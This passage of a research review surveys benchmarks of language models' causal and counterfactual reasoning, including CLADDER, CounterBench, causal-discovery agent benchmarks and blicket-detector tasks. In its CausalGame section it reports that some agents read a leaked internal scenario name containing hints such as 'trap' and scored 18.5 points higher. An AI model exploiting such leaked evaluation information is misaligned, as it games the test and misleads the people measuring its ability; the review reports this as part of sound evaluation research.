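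| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% |

Deterministic counterfactual questions give rules without probabilities and ask what would have happened if an event had not occurred. The forest scores at chance on these, while both reasoning models get about 94%. On collider bias questions, where the wording alone gives the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning gets only 70%. A model that had thoroughly learned the patterns in the generated questions would be unlikely to miss the easiest one.

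Reasoning also raises the overall scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 9 to 15 points, and their scores on deterministic counterfactuals by more than 20. It's unclear why writing out the steps would help so much if the models were only recognising familiar question forms. They may still use subtler patterns that the forest can't detect, but the comparison is evidence against their relying on the specific shortcuts in the study.

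The deletion tests are weaker evidence than they appear. In the promotion item, a reader who never saw the causal graph would still answer yes, by assuming that nothing else is going on. Readers can also get hints about the missing graph from the variable names and the choice of probabilities. About a quarter of the questions are "marginal" or "correlation" questions, which belong to Pearl's lowest level and need only ordinary probability. Small drops in accuracy after deleting the graph therefore show that these questions seldom require it, but not how a model uses the graph when it is there.

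A good reasoner can score above 50% even when a number is missing. Suppose a question asks which of two probabilities is higher, and both are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only one should guess that it is the higher one if it is above 0.5, and the lower one otherwise. This guess is right 75% of the time. With every number removed, a model can still use the wording of the collider questions or general knowledge about familiar variables. Using that general knowledge draws on causal knowledge rather than a quirk of CLADDER's generator, though it isn't the formal reasoning CLADDER is meant to measure.

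The single-token results are harder to justify, because replacing "hard-working" with "working" should not change a calculated probability. But the study labels the model GPT-5.2, its name for the version without reasoning. That version gets 75% on this type of question, while the version with reasoning gets 99%, so the fragility may mainly affect answers given without reasoning.

### The conflict over CounterBench

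Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on *CounterBench*, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions written by Chen, Singh and colleagues. Each question involves five to nine invented events, and half the answers are yes. A typical question gives a chain of causes from X to Y and asks whether Y would have occurred if X had not.

Frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest scored 79.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1% even with reasoning switched on, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain the low scores. All the commercial models were, however, prompted for a one-word answer.

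Chen and colleagues found something similar with older models. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.9%. Their structured prompting method, CoIn, raised GPT-4o to 89.4%, Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89.9% and DeepSeek-V3 to 91.8%. CoIn has the model extract the graph, go through abduction, action and prediction, and check the result. It seems odd that GPT-4o with CoIn beats GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning by 37 points on the same benchmark.

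Part of the explanation may be that CoIn's prompt also explains how to read the questions. The prompt, printed in full in the appendix to *CounterBench* (2025), includes worked examples and instructions for combining causes with AND, OR and NOT. These conventions can affect the answer. In one question, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through several further steps to Wrox. The model must decide whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. If events happen only when one of their listed causes does, then removing Nuv removes Druk, which brings about Plog and eventually Wrox, so the answer is yes. The model answered no with a plain prompt and with CausalCoT, an older step-by-step prompt without CoIn's conventions. With CausalCoT, it treated the absence of Druk as preventing Plog.

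One of CoIn's worked examples contains a contradiction. It says that pexu causes kraz, that pexu without kraz causes hwax, and that hwax has been observed. Read strictly, hwax can't occur, because pexu always causes kraz. The example still gives the answer "yes", which shows a model that it should answer despite the contradiction. The two doctoral students who averaged 97.75% on 200 CounterBench questions also had practice examples, detailed guidelines and a discussion of the standards before they began.

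Conventions probably aren't the full explanation, because the steps themselves seem to help. CausalCoT raised GPT-4o from 52.8% to 75.8% without CoIn's examples, which is about two thirds of the model's total improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning should be able to produce such steps itself, and it gets 93% on CLADDER's deterministic counterfactuals, which have similar wording but fewer variables. If longer chains were the only difficulty, its accuracy would probably decline gradually rather than drop to 52%.

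A score so close to 50% on a balanced test can also mean that a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's yes and no answers would show whether it did the same, and running it with CoIn's prompt would test the effect of the conventions. Until someone does this, the 52% is a result for one prompt and a poor estimate of how well the model can reason about counterfactuals.

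The forest's 79.1% also raises doubts about CounterBench, since a classifier using surface features shouldn't do so well on a test of counterfactual reasoning. Clarke and colleagues describe the score as transfer from CLADDER, though they don't clearly state which questions they trained the forest on. Either way, the frontier models fail on a benchmark where a classifier can score well using surface features. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that these models evidently don't rely on the same transferable combination of features as the forest.

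### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) penalises pattern matching by pairing similar questions about the same events that have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second is whether the monsoon causes both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will be wrong. Other pairs use the same templates with the answers reversed, so the model cannot learn the answer from the template.

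Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, scored 52.9% on the confounder questions before training. Training on answers alone left it at 52.4%, while training on written causal reasoning followed by the answer raised it to 89.2%. For chains of causes, it scored 63.9% with answer-only training and 69.0% with reasoning. For colliders, the scores were 65.5% and 85.6%. Adding irrelevant text before the reasoning during training reduced accuracy by about 16 points on average. A variant that gradually stopped training the model on the written steps lost about 9 points.

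Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that supervised reasoning steps ground the model's answers in causal structure. But the test questions don't supply a causal graph, so the model needs to know how the events are related, and the reasoning attached to each training question explains how the events in its test twin are related. The model may therefore have learned the graph from the training question and used it to answer the test question. That would be better than copying the training question's answer, but it would still be partly recall. Wang and colleagues tested no frontier model, so their results don't settle the dispute over CLADDER.

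### Checking more than the final answer

Yes-or-no scoring can give a model credit for bad reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues add that it hides why a model failed. Asking for a formula gives more information, but a correct formula can be marked wrong because it looks different from the one in the answer key. In the promotion item, for example, P(cost | promotion) and P(cost | do(promotion)) are equal, so either is correct. The corresponding quantities differ in the server example, where traffic is a confounder.

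*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program that checks whether one causal expression can be derived from another. It uses the do-calculus, whose three rules specify when one can drop an observation, drop an action or exchange one for the other without changing an expression's value. DoVerifier starts from one expression and applies these rules and ordinary probability until it reaches the other expression or runs out of permitted steps.

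On CLADDER, exact text matching marked 58% of Mistral-7B's formulas as correct, while GPT-4o as a judge accepted 80% and DoVerifier accepted 94%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose answers already resembled the key, DoVerifier raised the figure only from 88% to 90%. Scores can therefore underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. However, DoVerifier can work from a graph that the model drew, so it may accept a formula that follows from the wrong graph.

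He and colleagues also had the program report possible errors to the model, without revealing the correct formula. After one retry, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 73% to 93%, although some of that gain may have come simply from asking again.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) presents CALVER, a program that checks whether a model has the right graph and question, whether its method is valid, whether its calculation survives recomputation and whether its final answer follows. CALVER needs no answer key, which is useful because many causal questions have several correct answers. For example, an analyst might be able to remove confounding by adjusting for either of two variables. In a subset that Vaidya and colleagues audited, 11 of the 21 valid answers that CALVER selected differed from the one in the benchmark's key.

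Majority voting can also fail when a question has several correct answers. If 60% of a model's attempts are right but split evenly among four answers, each gets 15% of the votes and loses to a wrong answer with 40%. On 126 questions that ask for any one valid answer, CALVER selected a correct one 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for both majority voting and a language model judge. CALVER had an advantage because it applied the same validity rule that the researchers used for grading. The attempts also came from fairly small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

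### What would separate reasoning from pattern use

The drug example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell suggests a stricter test. With the same figures, the drug helps if the third variable is sex and harms if it is blood pressure measured after treatment. Two questions could therefore share every probability and nearly every word but have opposite answers because their causal graphs differ. A model that ignores the graph would answer both the same way and get one right. If the test gave credit only when both answers were correct, that model would score zero, while random guessing would average 25%.

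The deletion tests would reveal more if they allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer. A model that fills in a missing graph with a sensible default could then say that the question doesn't give enough information, and the share of impossible questions it answers confidently would directly measure how often it guesses. The tests should also state their conventions and use more than one prompt, so that misunderstanding what "causes" means doesn't count as a failure to reason.

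Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the question generator and all its output private, because releasing even sample questions lets models learn the patterns in them. Where that isn't practical, they suggest comparing every language model with a simple classifier trained on the public data. On CLADDER, this raises the baseline from 50% to 87%, and the current reasoning models score 5 to 8 points above that.

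Numerical answers would make lucky guesses rarer. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, reports both a pass rate and the size of numerical errors. In one of its comparisons, GPT-6, which is newer than any model in the CLADDER study, ranked first with a pass rate of 96.1% and a median relative error of 0.084. A test like this still needs the paired questions, because an agent can get an accurate number by a method that would fail on a different graph.

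## Can agents discover causes by experiment?

CLADDER questions state the causal graph, but an agent investigating an unfamiliar system has to find it. Often the agent has only existing records and must judge whether they support any causal advice. Sometimes it can also run experiments. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test this in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true graph and can check the agent's answer against it.

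### Total and direct effects

Suppose each unit of advertising brings the company's website 2 more units of traffic, and each unit of traffic adds 5 to the hosting bill (3 directly and 2 through the extra server, as in the server example). Advertising affects the bill only through traffic, so the causal graph is a chain from advertising to traffic to cost.

In the logs, advertising and cost rise and fall together, but among hours with the same traffic they are unrelated. Two other graphs produce the same pattern, one in which cost affects traffic and traffic affects advertising, and one in which traffic affects both advertising and cost. As in the server example, each graph can match the logs exactly if the noise is normally distributed.

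An experiment on traffic distinguishes the three graphs. The company sends automated visits to the site and watches whether advertising and cost change. If only cost changes, the chain runs from advertising to cost. If only advertising changes, it runs from cost to advertising, and if both change, traffic is their common cause.

An experiment on advertising is easier to misread. If the company raises advertising by one unit in randomly chosen hours and lets everything else respond, cost rises by 2 × 5 = 10. This is the total effect of advertising on cost, which includes every path between them. The direct effect is the change in cost when advertising rises and traffic stays fixed, which is zero here. An agent looking for the direct causes of cost would be wrong to include advertising, even though its experiment was randomised. The agent could also miss a real direct cause. If each unit of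 advertising came with a hosting discount of 10, the direct effect would be −10 and the total effect zero, so the same experiment would show no change in cost.

A controlled experiment avoids both mistakes by varying one candidate cause while holding the other relevant variables fixed, which isolates that cause's direct effect. A manager deciding whether to advertise doesn't need such an experiment, because she wants the total effect. Direct effects matter when someone needs to work out how a system is put together, and so predict what will happen when part of it is changed. The distinction between direct and total effects also applies when an agent experiments on its own trajectory, since an early step can affect the result through every step that follows.

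### Paying for evidence

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents run controlled experiments when they have to pay for data. It ran 13 models through 6,727 episodes. In each one, the agent had to name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. Variable names were random strings, so the agent could not rely on general knowledge. It could buy rows of observations cheaply or pay more for an experiment, in which it chose which variables to fix and two settings to compare. A single experiment could therefore vary one variable while holding another constant. The simulated worlds had no hidden confounders. Effects were linear in 3,802 episodes and could be curved in the other 2,925.

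When an agent wrongly included or omitted a cause, a program checked which experiments the agent had run on that variable and assigned the error to the earliest step that had gone wrong. Experimental design accounted for 94.4% of these errors in the linear episodes and 84.5% in those with curved effects. In these cases, the agent had never tested the variable, had tested it without holding the others fixed, or had collected too few samples.

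Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when Liu and colleagues designed the experiments for it. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds when given a controlled experiment on every candidate, and in 9 of the same 15 when the experiments measured total effects. The gap is only five worlds, but you would expect it from an agent that mistakes total effects for direct ones. In both conditions the agent could have collected more data to check. In another 15 runs it received the true graph and only had to estimate the effects, but it still ran no controlled experiments.

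This mistake causes a large share of errors only when some variables act through others. Uncontrolled tests accounted for 44% of errors in graphs with such paths and 1% in graphs without them. The agent also left more candidates unsettled in larger graphs, an average of 8.5 with 18 variables compared with 4.6 with 6 variables, but its accuracy on those it did settle hardly changed.

The 94.4% figure depends heavily on a scoring rule that counts only experiments as evidence. Because the agent could observe every relevant variable, an ordinary multiple regression on observational data could also have identified the direct causes. Liu and colleagues ran that regression on the rows each agent had obtained and reclassified the errors.

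| State of the evidence on the variable the agent got wrong | Counting experiments only | Counting observations too |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Tested without holding the others fixed | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Too few samples | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Enough evidence, wrong answer | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Still unresolved when the agent answered | 3.6% | 3.6% |

With observations included, design errors fall to about 31%. The second column favours the agents because it assumes an analysis they never did. Even so, 80% of the episodes contained enough observations to identify the causes, and in most cases the agents had not worked them out. The results therefore don't show that the agents' only weakness is in collecting evidence.

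One reason is that agents in the basic version had no tool for running a regression. With four simple statistical tools and the lowest budget, the agent found exactly the right causes in a larger share of episodes than it did without tools at 125 times that budget. A short script that ran the regression succeeded in 296 of 300 trials. On the same five graphs, six language models succeeded in a total of 16 of 48 episodes, usually with several times the script's budget.

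A 125-fold increase in budget also raised exact recovery from 17% to 78%, though not by improving the experiments. The agent ran no controlled experiments below the top budget, and at the top budget it ran at least one in only 15% of episodes. Instead, it used the larger budget to test more variables, which is often enough when few of them act through others. With curved effects, the median number of controlled experiments rose with the budget, from 4 to 14. But those figures pool 13 models, while the budget study with linear effects seems to have used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the difference may be due more to the models than to the curved effects.

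Capping the amount of data an agent could buy at once also helped. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the cap raised exact recovery from 21% to 64%, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. They think it works by setting a sensible sample size for the agent. That explains the better accuracy, but it's less clear why a smaller sample should prompt an agent to hold the other variables fixed.

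### Differences between models

Most of this evidence comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of the 3,091 errors in the study's breakdown by model. Stronger models behaved differently.

Six models worked on the same 15 linear problems. Two ran about ten controlled experiments per episode, and the other four ran at most one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, found exactly the right causes in 14 of the 15 problems (93%). The two weakest models scored 13% and 33% while settling almost none of the candidates by experiment. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can reach the right answer without the evidence to support it, although the scoring rule would also fail to credit a model that had reasoned correctly from observations.

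On a harder panel, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 36%, but each model had its own set of 11 problems. With curved effects, the Pro model did better, and its median error was about half the Flash model's. The rankings are not stable enough to use for choosing a model.

In another study, Liu and colleagues gave a written five-step procedure to three models that never ran controlled experiments unprompted. The version for curved effects tells the agent to take an observational sample, test each candidate cause while holding the others fixed, try at least four doses of each surviving cause, use the remaining budget where it reduces uncertainty most, and then stop. When the effects were linear, the three models averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per episode with the procedure, and their exact recovery rates reached 87%, 73% and 40%. OpenAI's GPT-6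 Astra scored 100% without it. These percentages fit scores of 13, 11, 6 and 15 out of 15, so a few different answers would change them a lot.

Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability. This fits the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, but two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted scored only 60% and 53%, below two of the three models that followed instructions. The results for curved effects support their conclusion better. With the procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median number of controlled experiments rose from zero to nine, and its error halved from 0.50 to 0.25. Eight stronger models had errors of 0.12 or less without the procedure. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran as many controlled experiments as most of them, so the remaining gap must come from how it chose the settings or analysed the results.

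### A classical algorithm as competitor

If a written procedure helps that much, an ordinary program that follows one should also do well. Deb and colleagues compared agents with such a program in their Active Causal Discovery Benchmark, released in September 2026. The program runs the PC algorithm on the observations, then picks the variable with the most undirected links and sets it to a high value. It labels neighbours whose averages change as effects of that variable and the others as causes. In the advertising chain, PC would leave both links undirected. One experiment on traffic would then settle the direction of both, since cost would change and advertising would not.

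The benchmark has 48 problems with four to seven variables each. The agent can fix only one variable at a time, and it submits the whole graph. Its score is the F1 for the arrows it draws.

The program scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Randomly drawn graphs scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. The random score is high because the graphs are dense. On the easiest level, five of the six possible links exist, so a random graph is bound to get some right. With sparser graphs, the random score fell to 16.9%. Deb and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a "benchmark audit and calibration report". They tested only two language models, with one prompt design.

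The program and the agents made different kinds of errors. Two thirds of the program's arrows were right, but it found only a third of the true arrows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 30% of them, but only 35% of the arrows it drew were right. Claude did better than the program on the two levels with the least data, where PC's statistical tests are unreliable. Experiments did not help Claude, which scored 36.1% when it could only observe and 31.7% when it could also intervene.

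Statistical tools lowered both models' scores here but helped a great deal in Causal Discovery Bench, perhaps because the tasks differ. In Liu and colleagues' worlds, a regression can find the direct causes of the outcome, but Deb and colleagues ask for the direction of every arrow, and tests on observational data can't determine all of them. Agents with the tools ran more tests, intervened less and left more links undirected.

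### Good results from the wrong explanation

An agent can also succeed at a practical task without finding the causal graph. In *CausaLab*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an agent receives measurements of some imaginary crystals, experiments on one of them, and predicts the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same equations. It must also state the causal graph it has inferred. On problems with six variables, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. With a mixture of observations and experiments, its accuracy fell to 80%, but the F1 of its graphs rose to 0.80.

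The agent can reach 92% even if it is wrong about how the crystal's other properties affect one another, because it can see all of those properties in the new crystal and needs only the equation for frequency. Those mistakes would matter if somebody then changed the crystal, which is the situation in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

Interventions in *CausaLab* also differ from do() because they add to a variable's baseline and leave its usual causes in place, like adding five servers to whatever number the server agent chooses. An agent that assumes it has fixed the variable will misread the result.

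Yang and colleagues attribute many failures to stopping too early. Agents typically left half of their experiments unused, but they did so in successful runs too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Failed runs, unlike successful ones, tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent already had. Asking GPT-5 mini to check its final hypothesis against those data raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%, or about six more correct answers in 50.

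Hidden variables and missing data make the task harder. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones by dividing protection among seven components. In one scenario, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, and bad weather sometimes destroys the antenna. The drones that return therefore tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that sees damage only on the drones that return may conclude that the antenna is a weak point and strengthen it, which gets more drones shot down. This is selection bias, a misleading pattern caused by which cases the observer gets to see. In other scenarios, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both a drone's altitude and its chance of failure, so altitude looks more important than it is.

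Agents could test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a design. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.0% survival, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs and 52.0% for random ones. Only 5–7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest, so extra reasoning made little difference.

The causal reasoning score comes from language-model judges that read a short report, and their scores agreed only moderately. For full credit, the report must give the causal chain, including intermediate steps, and propose a way to test it. An agent could understand the antenna problem and still lose marks for a brief explanation. But the designs also show weak causal reasoning. In about 10% of sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger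 one. Claude Opus 4.5 once reached 70% survival with an antenna setting of 5 but submitted 10.

Chance makes this mistake easy. If an agent divides its 200 drones into ten batches of 20, results for a design with a true survival rate of 70% will typically vary by about ten points, so a good design can easily look worse than a bad one. Knowing the mechanism protects against this. Among sessions that had seen 75–85% survival in testing, designs from agents that explained the mechanism did 3.0 points better in the final trial of 1,000 drones than in testing, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

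Before Chen and colleagues fixed a software leak, some agents found the scenario's internal name, which could include words such as "trap" and "shift". Survival in those trials was 18.5 points higher on average than without the leak. It seems that many agents could act on the right hypothesis once they had it, but did not think of it themselves.

### The blicket detector

Psychologists have used a much simpler task, the blicket detector, to study how people come up with causal hypotheses. A machine lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and whether any one of them is enough to light the machine or all of them must be present.

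In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text version of the task. The models reliably worked out "any one suffices" rules but struggled with "all needed" rules, even when the evidence for them was just as strong. This held across model families, sizes and prompts. The models' inferences resembled those of adults, who have a similar bias, while young children are more open to the "all needed" rule. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having the model list many hypotheses and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted.

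The bias is easy to mistake for a real difference in difficulty. Suppose there are four objects, A to D, and the blickets are A and B. If any one blicket suffices, testing each object alone gives on, on, off, off, which identifies the blickets. If all the blickets are needed, the same four tests all give off, and 11 possible sets of two or more blickets remain.

A learner can instead start with all four objects and leave out one at a time. If all blickets are needed, the machine turns off when A or B is missing and stays on when C or D is missing, so four tests again identify the blickets. If any one blicket is enough, the machine stays on every time and the learner finds out much less. The two rules are symmetric, so "all needed" is harder only for learners who habitually test one object at a time.

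In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults and six models chose their own tests on a four-object version. The table shows how many identified both the objects and the rule.

| Learner | Any one suffices | All needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
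| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

All six models did worse on "all needed", but GPT-5 did only slightly worse and still did better than the average adult. On successful runs with that rule it also used slightly fewer tests, 10.4 compared with 11.2. Samiei and colleagues write that strong models generally remain below the top human performers, but no model could have beaten those people, six per rule, because they were picked for getting everything right. The models' 24 trials were six problems run four times each, so the counts are less precise than they look.

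The adults did much better when they saw the results of their own tests. With the "all needed" rule, 69% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and 12% of those who proposed tests but then saw the results of someone else's. Yang and colleagues found a partial parallel in *CausaLab*. When they gave GPT-5 mini a well-chosen series of experiments instead of letting it choose its own, its predictions improved greatly but its graphs got worse.

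### Prompts and scaffolding

Agents may also choose poor tests because they look for confirmation. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 1960 experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and propose other triples to discover the rule behind them, which is any increasing sequence. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits, but only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 10, would reveal that the actual rule is broader. This isn't a causal task, but it isolates the choice of what to test.

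Models that proposed more triples that broke their own guess tended to find more rules. Jhaveri and colleagues then used prompts that had helped people, such as asking for a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect. They report that these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but these figures cover only the six models that reasoned before answering. The five models without reasoning averaged 19%. The "opposites" prompt raised this to 25%, but a prompt to track two complementary rules at once lowered it to 13%. Fine-tuning models on the improved behaviour also made them more successful at the blicket task, so the behaviour carries over to causal problems to some extent.

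By April 2026, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard blicket problem of both types without help (*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, 2026). Their prompt named the two possible rules in advance, which may have made the task much easier because the agent didn't have to think of the "all needed" rule itself.

They made the task harder by changing the rule without warning. At first the machine needed A and B, but after several activations it needed C, D and E instead. Some agents received a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence and verify the answer.

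Among agents that saw at least one activation after the change, the plan raised accuracy from 73.3% (22 of 30) to 93.9% (31 of 33).

That comparison leaves out agents that answered too soon to see any evidence of the change. Across all 50 runs, the plan made no real difference, as agents answered correctly 35 times without it and 34 times with it. Agents with the plan triggered the rule change more often, but in 14 runs they then gave the old answer straight away. Adding a monitor for signs of a changed rule cut this to 3 runs and raised overall accuracy to 90%.

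The full system gave no reliable benefit when the machine worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered. Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Amigo AI, tested only one main model. Their monitor used a second model to check whether a rule had worked for a while and then stopped, so the designers had already supplied the hypothesis the agent was supposed to discover.

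## How well do models reason about what would have happened?

In the server example, two equations and a record of one hour were enough to calculate that the hour, which cost 9, would have cost 7 with the usual number of servers. Most questions about what would have happened come without equations. Researchers also use "counterfactual" for three rather different tasks.

Some tests give the model the rules of a system and require a calculation, as in the server example. Others give it a false premise to combine with facts it already knows. If Paris were in Italy, for instance, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy. Open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, require the model to write an alternative history. Nobody knows the right answer, so graders have to judge the story.

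In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models on three kinds of counterfactual questions. CounterBench has formal questions about invented events, IfQA has short-answer questions with false premises, and WhatIfBench, which they wrote themselves, has open-ended questions.

| Model | CounterBench | IfQA | WhatIfBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 92.6% | 64.6 |
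| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 91.9% | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3% | 90.0% | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.7% | 90.4% | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.7% | 93.0% | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.0% | 89.7% | 52.0 |

The first two columns are percentages of correct answers, while the WhatIfBench score is a grade out of 100 for the quality of an explanation. The order of the models changes from test to test, although the IfQA scores are too close together for their order to mean much.

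Wang and colleagues measured 83.6% for GPT-5.5 on CounterBench, while Clarke and colleagues measured 50.3% for the same model with a prompt for a one-word answer. The low score probably had more to do with the prompt than with the model's ability. Wang and colleagues probably left out some of CounterBench's 1,200 questions, since several of their scores would be impossible with the full set, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points.

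### Computing the answer from stated rules

A question can look counterfactual and still not require abduction, the step that infers the hidden circumstances from the facts. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), by Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, argues that tests of language models tend to skip this step. The question then becomes an ordinary prediction about an intervention, and the scores make models look better than they are. Here is a small example with an if-else rule, the kind of rule they use in their training problems:

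> During a price surge, the bill is 3 × servers + 4. At other times it is 2 × servers + 4. The company ran 2 servers and paid 10. What would it have paid with 5 servers?

The bill was 10, so there must have been a surge, since 2 servers would otherwise have cost 8. The answer is therefore 3 × 5 + 4 = 19. If the question had mentioned the surge, the model could have calculated the answer without using the bill.

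The criticism applies to *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. With tutoring, the student would study 9 hours and score 85. The formula calculates this result from the tutoring and the family's income alone. It has no noise term, so it doesn't use the student's actual score of 78, and it gives 85 for every low-income student with tutoring.

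The study is still useful because it tests the parts of the task separately. Yang and colleagues ran seven models on 11 datasets of text, images, mathematics and code. Before each step, they gave the model the correct results of the earlier steps. The models usually drew the causal graph correctly, with F1 scores mostly above 0.9, though labels such as "exposure" and "outcome" nearly determine where the arrows go. The models were also good at spotting what the question had changed.

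Working out the consequences was harder, much more so for some models than others. GPT-5's F1 for the imagined outcome was at most 5 points below its F1 for identifying the actual outcome. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap was 24 to 39 points. Most of GPT-5's errors seem to have come from misreading the material, especially code and images, and few from having to imagine a change.

Some of the marking is also debatable. In one item, the model has to name the intermediate cause of a marathon runner's collapse. The expected answer is "dehydration", and Yang and colleagues treat "overexertion" as overthinking, but the text supports both answers about equally well.

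*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) does include abduction. Each question gives the model a Python program that defines up to ten variables, along with the results of one run, and asks what that run would have produced under a given change. GPT-5.5 answered 44.4% of the counterfactual questions correctly when the variables had nonsense names and 60.4% when they had medical ones.

An answer counts only if every variable is right, which helps explain why these scores are so much lower than the model's 94% on CLADDER's deterministic counterfactuals. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of ten variables right would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Astorga and colleagues also did not use the same inference settings for every model, so GPT-5.5 might do better with different settings.

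The scoring is lenient when the facts allow more than one answer. Suppose an alarm goes off if the load is high or a disk fails, and it went off while the load was high. Whether it would have gone off at low load depends on the disk, which nobody checked. The scoring rule would accept either yes or no, because each fits a possible state of the disk. A model therefore gets no credit for noticing that the facts don't settle the question.

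GPT-5.5 did about as well on these counterfactuals as on interventions, where it scored 45.0% and 61.3%, so abduction seems to have added little difficulty. One reason may be that the record of the run also includes every value the change doesn't affect, so there is less to calculate.

### When the premise contradicts what the model knows

To answer the question about the Eiffel Tower, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested whether models can do both, using yes-or-no questions about causes. Each question came with a premise that agreed with common knowledge, added to it, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The table gives their examples and the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 without fine-tuning.

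| Premise | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees: heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds: heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts: heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, with GPT-5 near 100% |

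Both models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted what they had learned, even though GPT-5 reasoned before answering. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score to about 90% on questions with added information but hardly helped on those with contradictions.

The questions themselves may explain part of this. Too much water kills a cactus whether or not deserts are expanding, so a careful reader could answer the cactus question either way. Yamin and colleagues produced the contradictory premises by prompting a language model for effects that are the opposite of the real ones, such as cancer leading to a longer life. What else would follow in such a world is not always obvious. The standard prompt also includes "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which could lead a model to use the facts it is supposed to set aside.

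Newer models seem to handle false premises when the question has a clear answer. All six models in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored about 90% or higher on IfQA. The dataset dates from 2023, though, so some of the models may have been trained on its questions.

Yamin and colleagues suspected that factuality training makes commercial models keep relying on stored facts. To remove that influence, they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, from scratch on an artificial set of linked facts. The networks learned to chain two facts. Fine-tuning on false premises then taught them the shortcut of repeating whatever place or thing the premise mentioned.

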